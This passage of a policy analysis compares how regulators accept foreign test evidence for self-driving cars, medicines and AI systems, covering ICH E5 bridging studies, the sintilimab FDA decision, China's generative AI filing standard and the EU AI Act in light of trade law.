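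### Waymo's slower entry

Waymo sells rides rather than cars, and its vehicles have no driver to take over, so it needs permission to operate as well as vehicle approval. In Japan, the transport ministry approves the automated vehicle, and each prefecture's public safety commission decides whether an operator may run it without a driver. Waymo began in Tokyo in 2025 by having local taxi drivers drive its cars manually through seven central wards to collect data. The supervised driving that followed is closer to a real local test, and driverless service would be the last stage.

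The company has also chosen London for expansion. Britain expects to use the UN rules for technical approval, but Gardner explains that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds authorization, operator licences and supervision in use. These additional requirements are easy to justify if they cover what the shared approval leaves out, such as who rescues passengers from a stalled car, but they would be hard to justify if British officials used them to repeat the braking tests.

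### Rules about data and nationality

China's rules make it harder for a foreign company to adapt its cars to local roads. Its 2021 rules on car data require companies to store important data in the country and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. A 2022 notice treats much of what a smart car records about its surroundings as surveying, which foreign companies may do only through a licensed Chinese mapping company.

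In January 2025, Elon Musk said that China would not let Tesla send its driving videos abroad and the United States would not let it train its driving system in China, so Tesla used publicly available videos of Chinese streets instead. China may have good reason to protect images of military sites, but its rules also deprive a foreign system of recordings that could make it safer on Chinese roads. A narrower rule could keep sensitive places out of the recordings and let companies send the rest abroad.

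The United States restricts suppliers rather than data. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans connected-car and automated driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control starting with model year 2027, and restricts hardware starting with model year 2030. Carmakers under such control may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even cars built there.

Neither government is testing how a car drives. The American rule addresses the risk that a foreign state could gain access to cars through their suppliers, which is the concern that governments raise under the security exceptions. The ban exempts software written before 17 March 2026 if no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains it afterwards. This fits the security concern well, because the same code is acceptable once the supplier can no longer change it. A ban on a carmaker regardless of the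 software it uses is much broader, and harder to explain by that risk alone.

### What carries over to AI

In car regulation, countries can share a test without having to accept each other's results. The new driving rules provide a shared test almost worldwide, but only the parties to the 1958 agreement must accept its results. AI safety institutes have begun to run tests together, but their governments could continue this for years while each still repeats the same test at its own border. Governments that promised to accept results would have to specify which test, which version of the model and which hazards the promise covers.

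Extending an approval to a new country also suits AI. The first regulator's evidence stays valid, and the second regulator checks only what differs in its own country, such as language, law or hospital equipment. AI systems also need monitoring after sale, as cars do, because they change often and tests before launch can miss rare faults. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the UN rules the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". Regulators should treat a first approval of an AI system the same way.

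Other features of car regulation depend on things that AI often lacks. Testers can work through a driving system's declared limits, such as certain roads or weather, but a general chatbot has no comparable list. Crashes leave wreckage and police reports, whereas a person who follows bad legal advice may never learn that it was bad, so monitoring would miss many failures. A manufacturer can also recall a faulty car, but a developer can't recall model weights that people have downloaded.

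Recognition of foreign test results is therefore most promising for narrow-purpose AI. A program that reads mammograms works with known scanners, and later diagnoses reveal many of its mistakes, so a second country could accept most of the first one's evidence and check the rest on its own images. For a general chatbot, a foreign approval would be useful only for the hazards that the foreign laboratory had tested.

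## What does drug approval teach about local evidence?

A medicine that is safe for most people in one country can be dangerous for many in another, because genes, habits and medical practice differ. Drug regulators therefore have to decide when foreign trials are enough and when they need results from local patients. They have had an agreed procedure for this since 1998.

### A drug that is riskier in some populations

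Carbamazepine treats epilepsy, nerve pain and bipolar disorder. In rare cases it causes a severe reaction in which the patient's skin blisters and detaches. The worst form kills more than 30% of those who get it. *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine* (Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk at about one in 400 for Han Chinese patients and one in 20,000 for Europeans.

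Most of this fifty-fold difference comes from a gene variant called HLA-B*15:02. It accounts for more than a third of all copies of the gene in some Southeast Asian populations, but at most 1% in Japan and Europe.

Researchers in Taiwan discovered the link in 2004 by studying patients who had suffered the reaction, according to *HLA Association with Drug-Induced Adverse Reactions*. A later Taiwanese study tested 4,855 people before treatment and gave other drugs to the 372 who carried the variant. None of the 4,120 who took carbamazepine had the reaction. At the earlier rate, about ten would have had it, and the chance of seeing no cases would have been less than one in 10,000.

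The American label recommends the genetic test for patients of Asian ancestry, according to *A Screening Test for HLA-B∗15:02* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). That category includes Japanese patients, who rarely carry the variant, and leaves out the few Europeans who do. Galloway and colleagues recommend testing patients in Britain whatever their ancestry. Doctors would have to test far more people to prevent each case. *Diagnostic Test Criteria for HLA Genotyping to Prevent Drug Hypersensitivity Reactions* puts the number at 400 to 2,800 in Asian populations and 60,000 in Canada. But the British guideline also covers a second variant, which is more common in Europeans and causes other reactions.

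A local trial would probably have missed this danger. From 2007 China required foreign companies to run a trial with at least 100 Chinese patients on the new drug and 100 on a comparison treatment. If one patient in 400 has the reaction, the chance of seeing even one case among 100 is

1 − (1 − 1/400)^100 ≈ 22%

Monitoring after launch revealed the problem, and a genetic test solved it. Both depended on local patients and doctors but did not require repeating the original trials.

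### When foreign trials are enough

The agreed procedure comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies write common technical guidelines. The United States, the European Union and Japan endorsed its guideline E5 in 1998, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998).

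"Ethnic factors" has a broad meaning here. It covers intrinsic factors such as genes and body weight, and extrinsic ones such as diet, smoking, medical practice and the way doctors run trials. A regulator works through three steps:

1. **Is the foreign data package complete?** The trials must meet the importing region's own standards, including a suitable comparison treatment and a suitable measure of success. It doesn't matter where they took place. The package must also show how the drug behaves in the bodies of people like those in the importing region, but the company may study such people abroad.
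2. **Is the drug sensitive to ethnic factors?** A drug is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if the body breaks it down mainly through one enzyme that varies genetically. A drug with a wide range of safe and effective doses is less likely to be.
3. **If there is a doubt, what study would settle it?** This is the bridging study, a limited study in the importing region that shows whether the foreign results hold there.

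The type of study depends on the doubt.

| Situation | Usual bridging study |
|---|---|
| The drug is insensitive, and medical practice is similar | None |
| The drug is sensitive, but the populations are alike and doctors know similar drugs well | None |
| The drug is sensitive and the populations differ, but medical practice is similar and doctors know similar drugs | A short study of a measurable effect, such as blood pressure |
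| The right dose is in doubt, medical practice differs, or the type of drug is new to the region | A controlled clinical trial |
| A worry about serious side effects remains | A safety study, with about 300 patients to detect harm that affects 1% |

If the results match, the regulator accepts the foreign trials. If local patients need a different dose for the same benefit and safety, the company can often adjust the dose without repeating the main trials. The company needs further trials only if the bridging study fails to confirm safety and benefit. One successful bridging study should normally be enough.

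This approach resembles the necessity test in trade law, because the regulator asks for the smallest study that answers a specific question. But E5 is only guidance, and it allows regulators with little experience of foreign data to request a bridging study even for an ethnically insensitive drug. A cautious or protectionist agency could rely on that allowance for years.

### One trial across many countries

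Bridging studies were often small, and they usually began after the main trials had finished elsewhere, so patients in the second region had to wait. ICH's guideline E17, adopted in 2017, encourages companies to run one trial in several regions at once. Before the trial starts, companies identify the factors that might vary between regions, decide how many patients to recruit in each, and specify which regions they will analyse together. Regulators then check whether the results are consistent.

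That check is difficult because each country contributes only some of the patients. If a country supplies a share *s* of them, the random error in its result is about 1/√*s* times the error in the whole trial, or about 3.2 times for a country with 10% of the patients. Suppose a drug works equally well everywhere, and its true benefit is three times the random error of the whole trial. The chance that it appears useless or harmful in a country with 10% of the patients is still about 17%. If ten countries each supply a tenth of the patients, the chance that at least one gets such a result is about 85%.

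A regulator who insists on a good result from local patients alone will therefore reject some drugs by chance. Pooling countries with similar patients and medical practice reduces this problem, but it requires a national regulator to rely partly on data from patients in neighbouring countries, which some regulators have been slow to accept. Skerritt, Chan and Chakravarty (2026), in *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia*, report that South Korea's written rules don't usually set a number of local participants, but that regulators often tell companies the number they expect. A foreign government would find it hard to challenge an unpublished requirement.

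### Why Asian regulators relaxed their rules

From 2007, Japan generally required a local phase 1 trial, a small early study of safety and dose, and it began easing the rule in 2014, according to Citeline's *Japan Planning To Expand Phase I Waivers*. By then many new drugs came from small foreign companies that thought about Japan only when their large international trials were about to start. If Japan insisted on an extra study first, its patients could miss the trial and perhaps the drug. Under the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Basic principles for conducting phase 1 studies in Japanese* (December 2023), a company no longer needs a separate Japanese phase 1 study unless the available data leave a doubt about safety. The ministry still advises more care with drugs such as cancer treatments that often cause serious side effects and have a narrow safety margin.

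In October 2024 the ministry issued a further notice, on rare-disease drugs whose main trials took place entirely abroad. It acknowledged that some companies had abandoned development in Japan because regulators required additional trials there, according to the English text on the website of Japan's drug agency, the PMDA.

China's old rules were stricter. They required a separate Chinese trial and barred a foreign company from applying until another country had approved its drug. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the accepting foreign clinical data policy improve innovation investment*, report that only 79 of the 291 new drugs the FDA approved between 2004 and 2014 had reached China, about three years later on average. China dropped the foreign-approval rule in 2017 and published criteria for accepting foreign data in July 2018. Regulators now accept such data fully, partly or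 not at all, depending on the data's quality and completeness and on the drug's sensitivity to ethnic factors.

In India, by contrast, critics accused multinational companies of using patients there as guinea pigs, and an official review recommended that regulators consider ethnic differences when they assess a drug, according to *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India*. These concerns can conflict, because repeating a trial in India to check for ethnic differences exposes more Indian patients to an experiment. In August 2024 India's regulator waived local trials for five groups of drugs already approved in the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada or the European Union. The groups include drugs for rare diseases, gene therapies, and drugs significantly better than existing treatments.

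### What the delays cost and what the repeat trials found

Access to foreign drugs in China improved after the reforms, but less than the change in the rules might suggest. Tang and Yang (2026), in *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China*, counted 82 foreign drugs approved between 2010 and 2017 and 279 between 2018 and 2025. The median delay after American approval fell from 1,442 days to 1,188, still more than three years. The median was 737.5 days for drugs that China approved on the basis of international trials with Chinese participants. The overall median may understate the reforms' effect, because companies could now also bring in older drugs, whose long delays are included in the figures. Some of the delay also comes from companies that choose to apply late.

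It is harder to find out how often repeat trials discovered something important, partly because researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. The nearest measure comes from American drug labels. In a review, Skerritt and colleagues cite a study of 620 new drugs approved between 2008 and 2023. The labels of about 40 drugs (6.5%) reported ethnic differences in how the body processes the drug, but only about 10 (1.6%) reported differences in safety and about 4 (0.6%) in benefit. These figures may be too low, because labels can't report differences that the trials were too small to detect. Two of the review's three authors work for Eli Lilly, a drug company that would save money if regulators required fewer local trials.

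Even so, the figures support E5's approach of looking for a reason to expect a difference before asking for a study. Requiring a full trial for every drug delays hundreds of them to catch a few problems, and the carbamazepine example shows that the trials may miss those problems anyway.

China's old rules also protected domestic companies. Jiang and colleagues write that the delays greatly benefited Chinese firms, many of which developed modified versions of foreign drugs while the originals were waiting for approval. The required Chinese trials at least produced information about patients, unlike Turkey's demand that companies make medicines locally. But the rules required these trials even when there was no reason to expect Chinese patients to respond differently. The foreign-approval rule may have spared Chinese patients from trying a drug first, but it also guaranteed that they would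 get it later than patients abroad. After the reforms, the 104 listed firms in the study responded to the new competition by investing more in research, although China changed several other drug policies in the same years.

### Sintilimab

In 2022 the United States had to decide whether a trial conducted entirely in China was enough to approve sintilimab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. The Chinese company Innovent developed the drug, with Eli Lilly as its partner. In the trial of 397 people with advanced lung cancer, patients who received sintilimab and chemotherapy went a median of 8.9 months before their disease worsened or they died, compared with 5.0 months for those who received a placebo and chemotherapy.

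American rules allow approval on foreign data alone if the data apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators are competent, and the FDA can verify the results. The FDA asked its cancer advisers whether Innovent should first run more trials to show that its drug's results applied in the United States. They voted 14 to 1 that it should, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). The next month, the FDA declined to approve the drug.

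Innovent Biologics had followed E5 closely. Its *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2022) argued that sintilimab was insensitive to ethnic factors. American lung cancer patients weigh about 15 kg more than Chinese ones, but this would lower their exposure to the drug by only about 10%. Less than half the planned dose blocked more than 95% of the drug's targets on the immune cells tested. Similar antibodies had worked about equally well in Asian and non-Asian patients.

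The FDA's best objection was to the trial's design and had little to do with ethnicity. Singh (2022), in *FDA Opening Remarks*, pointed out that the trial compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone. Three days before the first patient enrolled, the FDA had given full approval to a similar antibody, pembrolizumab, which helped patients live longer when added to chemotherapy. Few American doctors would have put patients in a trial that denied half or a third of them this treatment. The trial also wasn't designed to show formally that sintilimab extended life. In E5's terms, the package failed the first step, as an American trial with the same design would have, so a bridging study could not fix the problem.

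Other objections depended more on where the trial took place. The patients were all Chinese, and they were younger and more often male than typical American patients. But the main pembrolizumab trial was not very representative either. Black patients made up 2.3% of that trial, compared with about 15% of Americans with this cancer, by the FDA's estimate. The advisers were convinced that sintilimab worked and did not expect its effects to be extraordinarily different in Americans, so the demand for a diverse trial looks more like a general policy on drug development than a response to a specific doubt about this drug.

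Someone who suspected protection could add that most of the approved rivals came from American companies, and that the trial the FDA suggested, which would have compared survival on sintilimab with survival on one of those rivals, would have kept a competitor out for years. Pink Sheet's *Innovent/Lilly’s Sintilimab, Developed In China, May Be Headed For Troubled US Waters* reported that Singh and Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, had also set out their objections in an article before the meeting. But Eli Lilly, an American company, stood to profit from approval, and the suggested trial would have shown American doctors how sintilimab compared with a drug they could already prescribe.

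Earlier American practice fits scientific caution better than bias against Chinese data, though not perfectly. American rules have allowed approval on foreign data alone since 1985, although one adviser told the meeting that no country would accept data from a single foreign country, according to OncLive's *ODAC Votes Against Frontline Sintilimab Chemo for Nonsquamous NSCLC*. In 2019 the FDA approved zanubrutinib, a Chinese company's lymphoma drug, on trial data mainly from Chinese patients, as *Accelerating cancer therapy review* notes. In 2023 it approved toripalimab, a Chinese antibody of the same type as sintilimab, for a rare throat cancer, after trials in Asia.

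The FDA explains such differences by unmet need, saying it is more flexible when a disease is rare or patients have no good treatment. Unmet need is a sensible reason to accept more uncertainty, but it doesn't make Chinese results any more applicable to Americans. The outdated comparison in the sintilimab trial was a sufficient reason to refuse approval, but the trial's location in China was not sufficient by itself if the FDA could accept the same uncertainty for zanubrutinib.

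### Local patients and AI medical devices

Regulators of medical devices ask similar questions about AI. For the highest-risk devices, the United States will rely on foreign data alone under the same three conditions as for drugs. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI devices generally, the FDA asked developers to show that their test data represent the device's intended patients, and to report results for relevant subgroups.

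European guidance on clinical evaluation asks manufacturers who rely on foreign studies to consider whether the results transfer to European patients. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to take account of the geographical setting in which a high-risk system will be used, but in 2026 it does not yet apply to medical devices. China has had guidelines on foreign trial data for devices since 2018. Reviewers there consider whether differences in patients, clinical conditions or technical requirements could change the result, and if so, they can ask for Chinese evidence. Both Europe and China can accept foreign data if the developer shows that the data fit local patients and practice.

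E5's steps can make these questions more precise. Suppose a company has tested a mammogram-reading program in Britain, where two people normally read each image, and wants to sell it in the United States, where usually only one does. If the British study tested the program as a replacement for the second reader, it may not show how well the program would work in American practice, even if the women in both countries are similar. This is the same problem as with sintilimab, and the regulator should deal with it first.

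A regulator should next ask what might make the program behave differently. The carbamazepine case shows the risk of using nationality as a substitute for the real cause. For a mammography program, the cause may be the scanner, as it was in London, so the regulator should ask which scanners the foreign study used before asking which country it took place in.

A bridging study for such a program can be much cheaper than one for a drug, because the program can read images that hospitals have already stored. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the company needs about

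n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 140

images of breasts with cancer. If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, a new study would have to screen 20,000 women to find that many. An archive could supply them in days, along with healthy women's images to measure false alarms. It should include cancers that doctors missed at first and found later, or the program will be tested only on the ones that people can already see. A regulator who has access to such an archive would find it hard to justify a new trial just to check accuracy, although a trial might still be necessary to find out how doctors respond to the program's advice.

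### Where AI differs from medicines

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, so a bridging study can remain useful for decades, but an AI system may change several times a year. If a local study takes six months and the supplier updates its model every three months, the results will always describe an old version. The FDA lets device manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, together with the tests each new version must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. A country that requires local evidence could do the same by keeping a set of local images and testing every significant update on it. It would have to keep the images secret so that developers could not train on them.

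Regulators also approve a drug for particular diseases, though doctors sometimes prescribe it for others. A general chatbot has no such limits, so a bridging study would have no single measure of success or group of people to represent.

The second step of E5 is the hardest to apply to AI. Chemists can often predict from a drug's structure and the enzymes that break it down whether its effects will vary between populations. Nobody can yet examine a large AI model and predict as reliably where it will fail. Regulators therefore have less reason to presume that a model will work equally well in their country, and more reason to run a quick local check. They would still need a specific doubt to justify a larger study, because without one they would not know what to look for.

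## Do Chinese and European approval rules hold foreign AI to a different standard?

China already checks chatbots before the public can use them, and the European Union will soon require developers of high-risk AI to use data suited to the place where people will use the system. The wording of both sets of rules is mostly neutral about a supplier's nationality. Separating the requirements for all providers from those that apply only to foreign ones helps show whether the rules burden foreign suppliers more in practice.

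### What China requires of every provider

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. According to the English text in AGORA (2023), a database of AI laws, they apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only for research or for its own staff is exempt. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as most public chatbots could, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator.

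In China, filing an AI service works as an approval. The provider assesses its own service and submits a report, which officials review. When Mercedes-Benz filed a voice assistant for its cars, the city of Beijing recommended it and several national authorities reviewed it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Search and ranking algorithms in the same product need a separate filing, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). A product that only calls on a model already on file can use a shorter procedure called registration.

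By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). In the first phase of an enforcement campaign that began in April 2026, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products for failings that included missing filings, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

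A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out the details of the assessment since November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard, lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the state, pornography and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

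| What the provider checks | Minimum size of the check | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
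| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A model should answer some questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a foreign developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid Chinese politics altogether. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting risky content, update it weekly, and repeat the assessment after important changes to the model.

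With a sample of 1,000 questions, luck has little effect on the result. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% pass mark, while one that does so 92% of the time has about a 99% chance. But the provider compiles the question bank, so it can influence how hard the test is. The pass mark also applies to all the risks combined. If one risk accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank, about 25 of them will appear in the sample. A model could fail every question on four such risks and still pass if all its other answers were acceptable.

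The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) translates an earlier version, which told providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological weapons, but did not list these among the risks to test. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), the standards reflect the leadership's concern that AI could produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. A Chinese filing is therefore better evidence that a chatbot follows China's content rules than that it lacks dangerous abilities.

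### Who may file, and whose models have passed?

The interim measures don't reserve filing for Chinese companies. Article 23 says that foreign investors must follow China's investment laws, and Article 20 lets the regulator arrange technical measures, such as blocking, against services from abroad that break the rules. *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, by AppInChina, a company that helps foreign businesses enter China, says that wholly foreign-owned firms in the country may apply but can find approval hard to get.

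Foreign developers can face two obstacles in China that Chinese developers do not. Providers file through the local cyberspace office, so in practice a foreign developer needs a company in China. It may also need a Chinese partner, because China has long limited foreign ownership of many online services to 50%, although it began lifting the limit in pilot areas in 2024.

Some foreign companies have won approval in China. The Mercedes-Benz assistant, approved by November 2025, was the first from a foreign company among the 163 models then on file in Beijing. In July 2026 the national regulator announced that seven AI services for phones had completed the filing. According to Merits & Tree, they belong to Apple, Samsung, Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Nubia.

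The models behind these foreign brands are at least partly Chinese. Mercedes-Benz uses Skylark, a model from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Samsung's phones will carry a model by ModelBest, a Beijing start-up. Apple's partners are Alibaba and, reportedly, Baidu, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026).

Apple Intelligence is the closest China has come to approving a foreign model. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) describes Apple Intelligence and Alibaba's Qwen as separate large language models, each with its own filing number. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) reports that Qwen will support "selected functions", so Apple's own models may run the others. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that China has approved a model trained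 by a foreign company. There is no sign that it has approved a foreign developer's general chatbot.

Apple plans its first consumer release of Apple Intelligence in China for December 2026, more than two years after the US launch in October 2024. It obtained a registration for phones and, four months later, another for tablets and laptops. If the model and its safeguards are the same on each device, the second registration adds little to safety.

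The companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't offer them in mainland China, so their absence doesn't show that Chinese officials would reject them. OpenAI began blocking developers there in July 2024, and Anthropic extended its ban in September 2025 to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. China also blocks many American websites. Until one of these companies applies for approval, nobody can know how the regulator would treat it.

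### Where the Chinese rules weigh more on foreign models

Under the 2024 requirements, a company that built a service on someone else's foundation model had to choose one already on file. A start-up in Shanghai could use Qwen but not GPT. The main requirements of the 2025 standard omit this rule and an earlier ban on training with information that China blocks.

The change may make little practical difference. AppInChina still tells companies to use only outside AI services that are on file, and the shorter registration procedure is open only to products that use filed models. Chambers says products that rely on foreign online services have a regulatory "vulnerability" because those services are outside Chinese jurisdiction. A local business therefore has good reason to choose a Chinese model even if a foreign one would give safer answers.

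The standard also distinguishes between foreign and domestic training data. A provider that needs foreign data must combine them with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, but the standard gives no figure. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a Chinese-language encyclopaedia from Taipei would count as foreign. The rule applies to Chinese developers too, but a foreign developer has usually trained mostly on sources outside China and can't tell in advance what proportion an official will accept.

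Foreign companies also had less influence on the standard. The organizations that drafted it included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, but no foreign AI developer. China issued the standard on 25 April 2025, the committee responsible posted it on its website on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 November. A foreign developer that waited for the posted text therefore lost about two of the six months it had to prepare, while the Chinese drafters already knew roughly what the standard would require.

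China could reply that GB/T standards are formally voluntary, but that defence is weak if officials use the standard to decide which services to approve, and according to its own text the standard supports filing. The United States has made this kind of argument in the WTO's TBT Committee about a draft Chinese standard on vehicle cybersecurity. Lachmann reports that the United States regarded the draft as a de facto requirement despite its apparently non-governmental origin.

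### Content review and the right to import

The WTO has ruled on a similar Chinese system. In 2007 the United States complained that China let only selected state-owned companies import books, newspapers, films and recordings. China had promised when it joined the WTO in 2001 to let all enterprises in the country import most goods within three years. The same dispute established that China's promise on sound recordings covered electronic distribution.

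In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), China argued that its chosen importers protected public morals by checking the content of imports. The WTO Appellate Body ruled that China could use the public morals exception in GATT Article XX(a) to defend a breach of its promise on importing. The United States challenged China's limits on who could import, but not its right to review content. The panel proceeded on the basis that the banned material could harm public morals in China.

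China lost that argument. The panel accepted that requiring importers to have qualified staff could improve the review, but it did not see how state ownership of the importer would. The United States proposed that the government review the content itself and let other companies import whatever passed. China replied that this would be too burdensome, but it gave too little evidence of the burden, and its officials already made the final decision on some products. The Appellate Body agreed that the alternative was reasonably available.

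China's current AI rules avoid the worst fault of the old import system, because foreign-owned companies can file and officials review the result. If China accepted only Chinese models because it didn't trust foreign developers to keep out banned content, the 2009 ruling would be a strong argument against that policy, since officials could test a foreign model over the internet with the same 1,000 questions. The 2024 rule on foundation models would be open to the same objection if foreign developers could not get their models on file.

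The ruling might not help foreign chatbot providers, however, because China's promise on importing applied to goods, and a chatbot used over the internet is a service. China has opened some data-processing services to foreign suppliers, but for online information services it promised access only through joint ventures with at most 50% foreign ownership. If a panel classified chatbots as online information services, it could find the ownership limit lawful without considering public morals.

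China's best justification for requiring a local company is enforcement. Officials can inspect a company in Shanghai and punish it if its chatbot breaks the law, while a company in California can ignore them. But this doesn't explain why Chinese investors should own half of the local company, since officials can give orders to a wholly foreign-owned subsidiary and fine it just as easily.

The content rules themselves are harder for a foreign supplier to challenge, because Chinese chatbots must follow them too and the WTO lets each country define its own public morals. The supplier's best argument would be that the rules cover more than public morals. Keeping pornography from children is plainly a moral matter, but protecting the "national image" from criticism may not be. The United States did not raise that question in the 2009 case, so the ruling did not settle it.

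### What Europe asks about local data

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that supplies AI in the EU, wherever it is based, and most of its duties are the same for foreign and European providers. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants, to decide who gets credit, and in some medical devices. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them.

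| Date | Which rules apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, with fines by the European Commission possible from August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws cover, such as medical devices |

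Article 10(4) requires the data for a high-risk system to take account of features particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it, but only as far as the system's purpose requires. For example, a program that ranks job applicants in Germany needs data that reflect German qualifications and careers, while one that finds cracks in steel may need no German data.

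The European rule requires data that represent the local population, wherever the data are held. A developer in Ohio can meet it with records of German applicants stored in Ohio, if it obtained and transferred them lawfully. A Swedish developer that had trained only on Swedish applicants would have the same problem in Germany as an American developer that had trained only on American ones. The Chinese standard distinguishes between data sources inside China and those outside it.

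Under Article 42(1), regulators must presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the local setting. The training condition may cause difficulty because some systems work well without local training data. For example, a driving policy trained only on American maps did almost exactly as well in Singapore as one whose training included Singapore. A high-risk system that adapted equally well would not get the presumption, however good its local test results were. Its developer could still try to show compliance in another way, but would have less certainty.

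A foreign government could argue that Europe should base the presumption on local test results alone, since the TBT Agreement calls for rules about performance rather than design wherever appropriate. The argument is convincing for a system that finds tumours, because later diagnoses reveal its mistakes. It is weaker for hiring, because nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so an employer may never discover that the system is unfair to people with foreign qualifications. Looking at the training data can reveal a risk that ordinary tests miss.

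### Who assesses a high-risk system?

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, most developers of systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses may assess themselves. An American company that makes hiring software can do the assessment in the United States, using the same procedure as a French company. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessment unless the developer has fully applied European standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the assessment procedure in existing product law, which often involves an outside body.

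These outside bodies, which EU law calls notified bodies, normally have to be established in a member state. Article 39 allows a foreign body to do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. Even a competent laboratory in Seoul or Shenzhen can't qualify until its government negotiates an agreement.

The EU's justification is that its governments must be able to supervise the people who approve dangerous products. If a notified body in Munich does poor work, German authorities can inspect it and withdraw its status, but they have no such power over a laboratory in Shenzhen. An agreement can settle who supervises the foreign laboratory and what happens if it does poor work.

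The EU could accept the laboratory's measurements without letting it make the final decision. The Act partly allows this, since a notified body may subcontract tests or use a subsidiary as long as it remains responsible for the work. A European body could therefore have tests run in Shenzhen and check the results itself. The foreign supplier would still have to pay the European body, but so does a European supplier whose product needs an outside assessment.

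Updates need fewer repeat assessments under the Act than under a rule that requires every version to pass again. As with medical devices in the United States, a developer can describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new assessment. An unplanned substantial change still requires one, wherever the developer is based.

### Europe's duty to appoint a representative

The clearest extra burden on foreign suppliers is having to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU. Article 22 of the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to do this before it offers a high-risk system in the EU, and Article 54 imposes a similar duty on foreign providers of general-purpose models. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years, and answers the authorities' questions.

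The representative must give up the role and tell the authorities if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. The provider then has to find another representative or stop supplying the system. This gives the authorities some influence over a company they might otherwise be unable to reach.

A European provider needs no representative because it already has an address in the EU, so the difference in treatment has a plausible reason. A foreign company with a European subsidiary can appoint the subsidiary. For a small developer, an electronic contact point and an online store of documents might cost less. That would be enough if the company cooperated, but the authorities would have no one within reach if it stopped answering.

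Developers of open-source general-purpose models don't need a representative under Article 54 unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption helps Chinese companies, which publish many of the leading open models. But the Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and most models above that threshold are American or Chinese.

The EU doesn't seem to have set this threshold just above the size of its own companies, as Chander warned a government could. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral, took about twice the threshold amount of computing. Mistral therefore has to consider the extra duties to test its largest models and reduce their risks, much as its American rivals do.

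European politicians hope that regulation will help European industry. The European Parliament's resolution *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) describes the AI Act as a benchmark that can keep trade "open and predictable". It also says that Europe's rules can become "a competitive advantage" if other countries value them, and calls for less dependence on non-EU providers. This is evidence of mixed motives, but the resolution isn't binding, and the Parliament adopted it two years after the Act. European developers aren't exempt from the Act's duties on data and assessment.

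### China's complaint and the European bans

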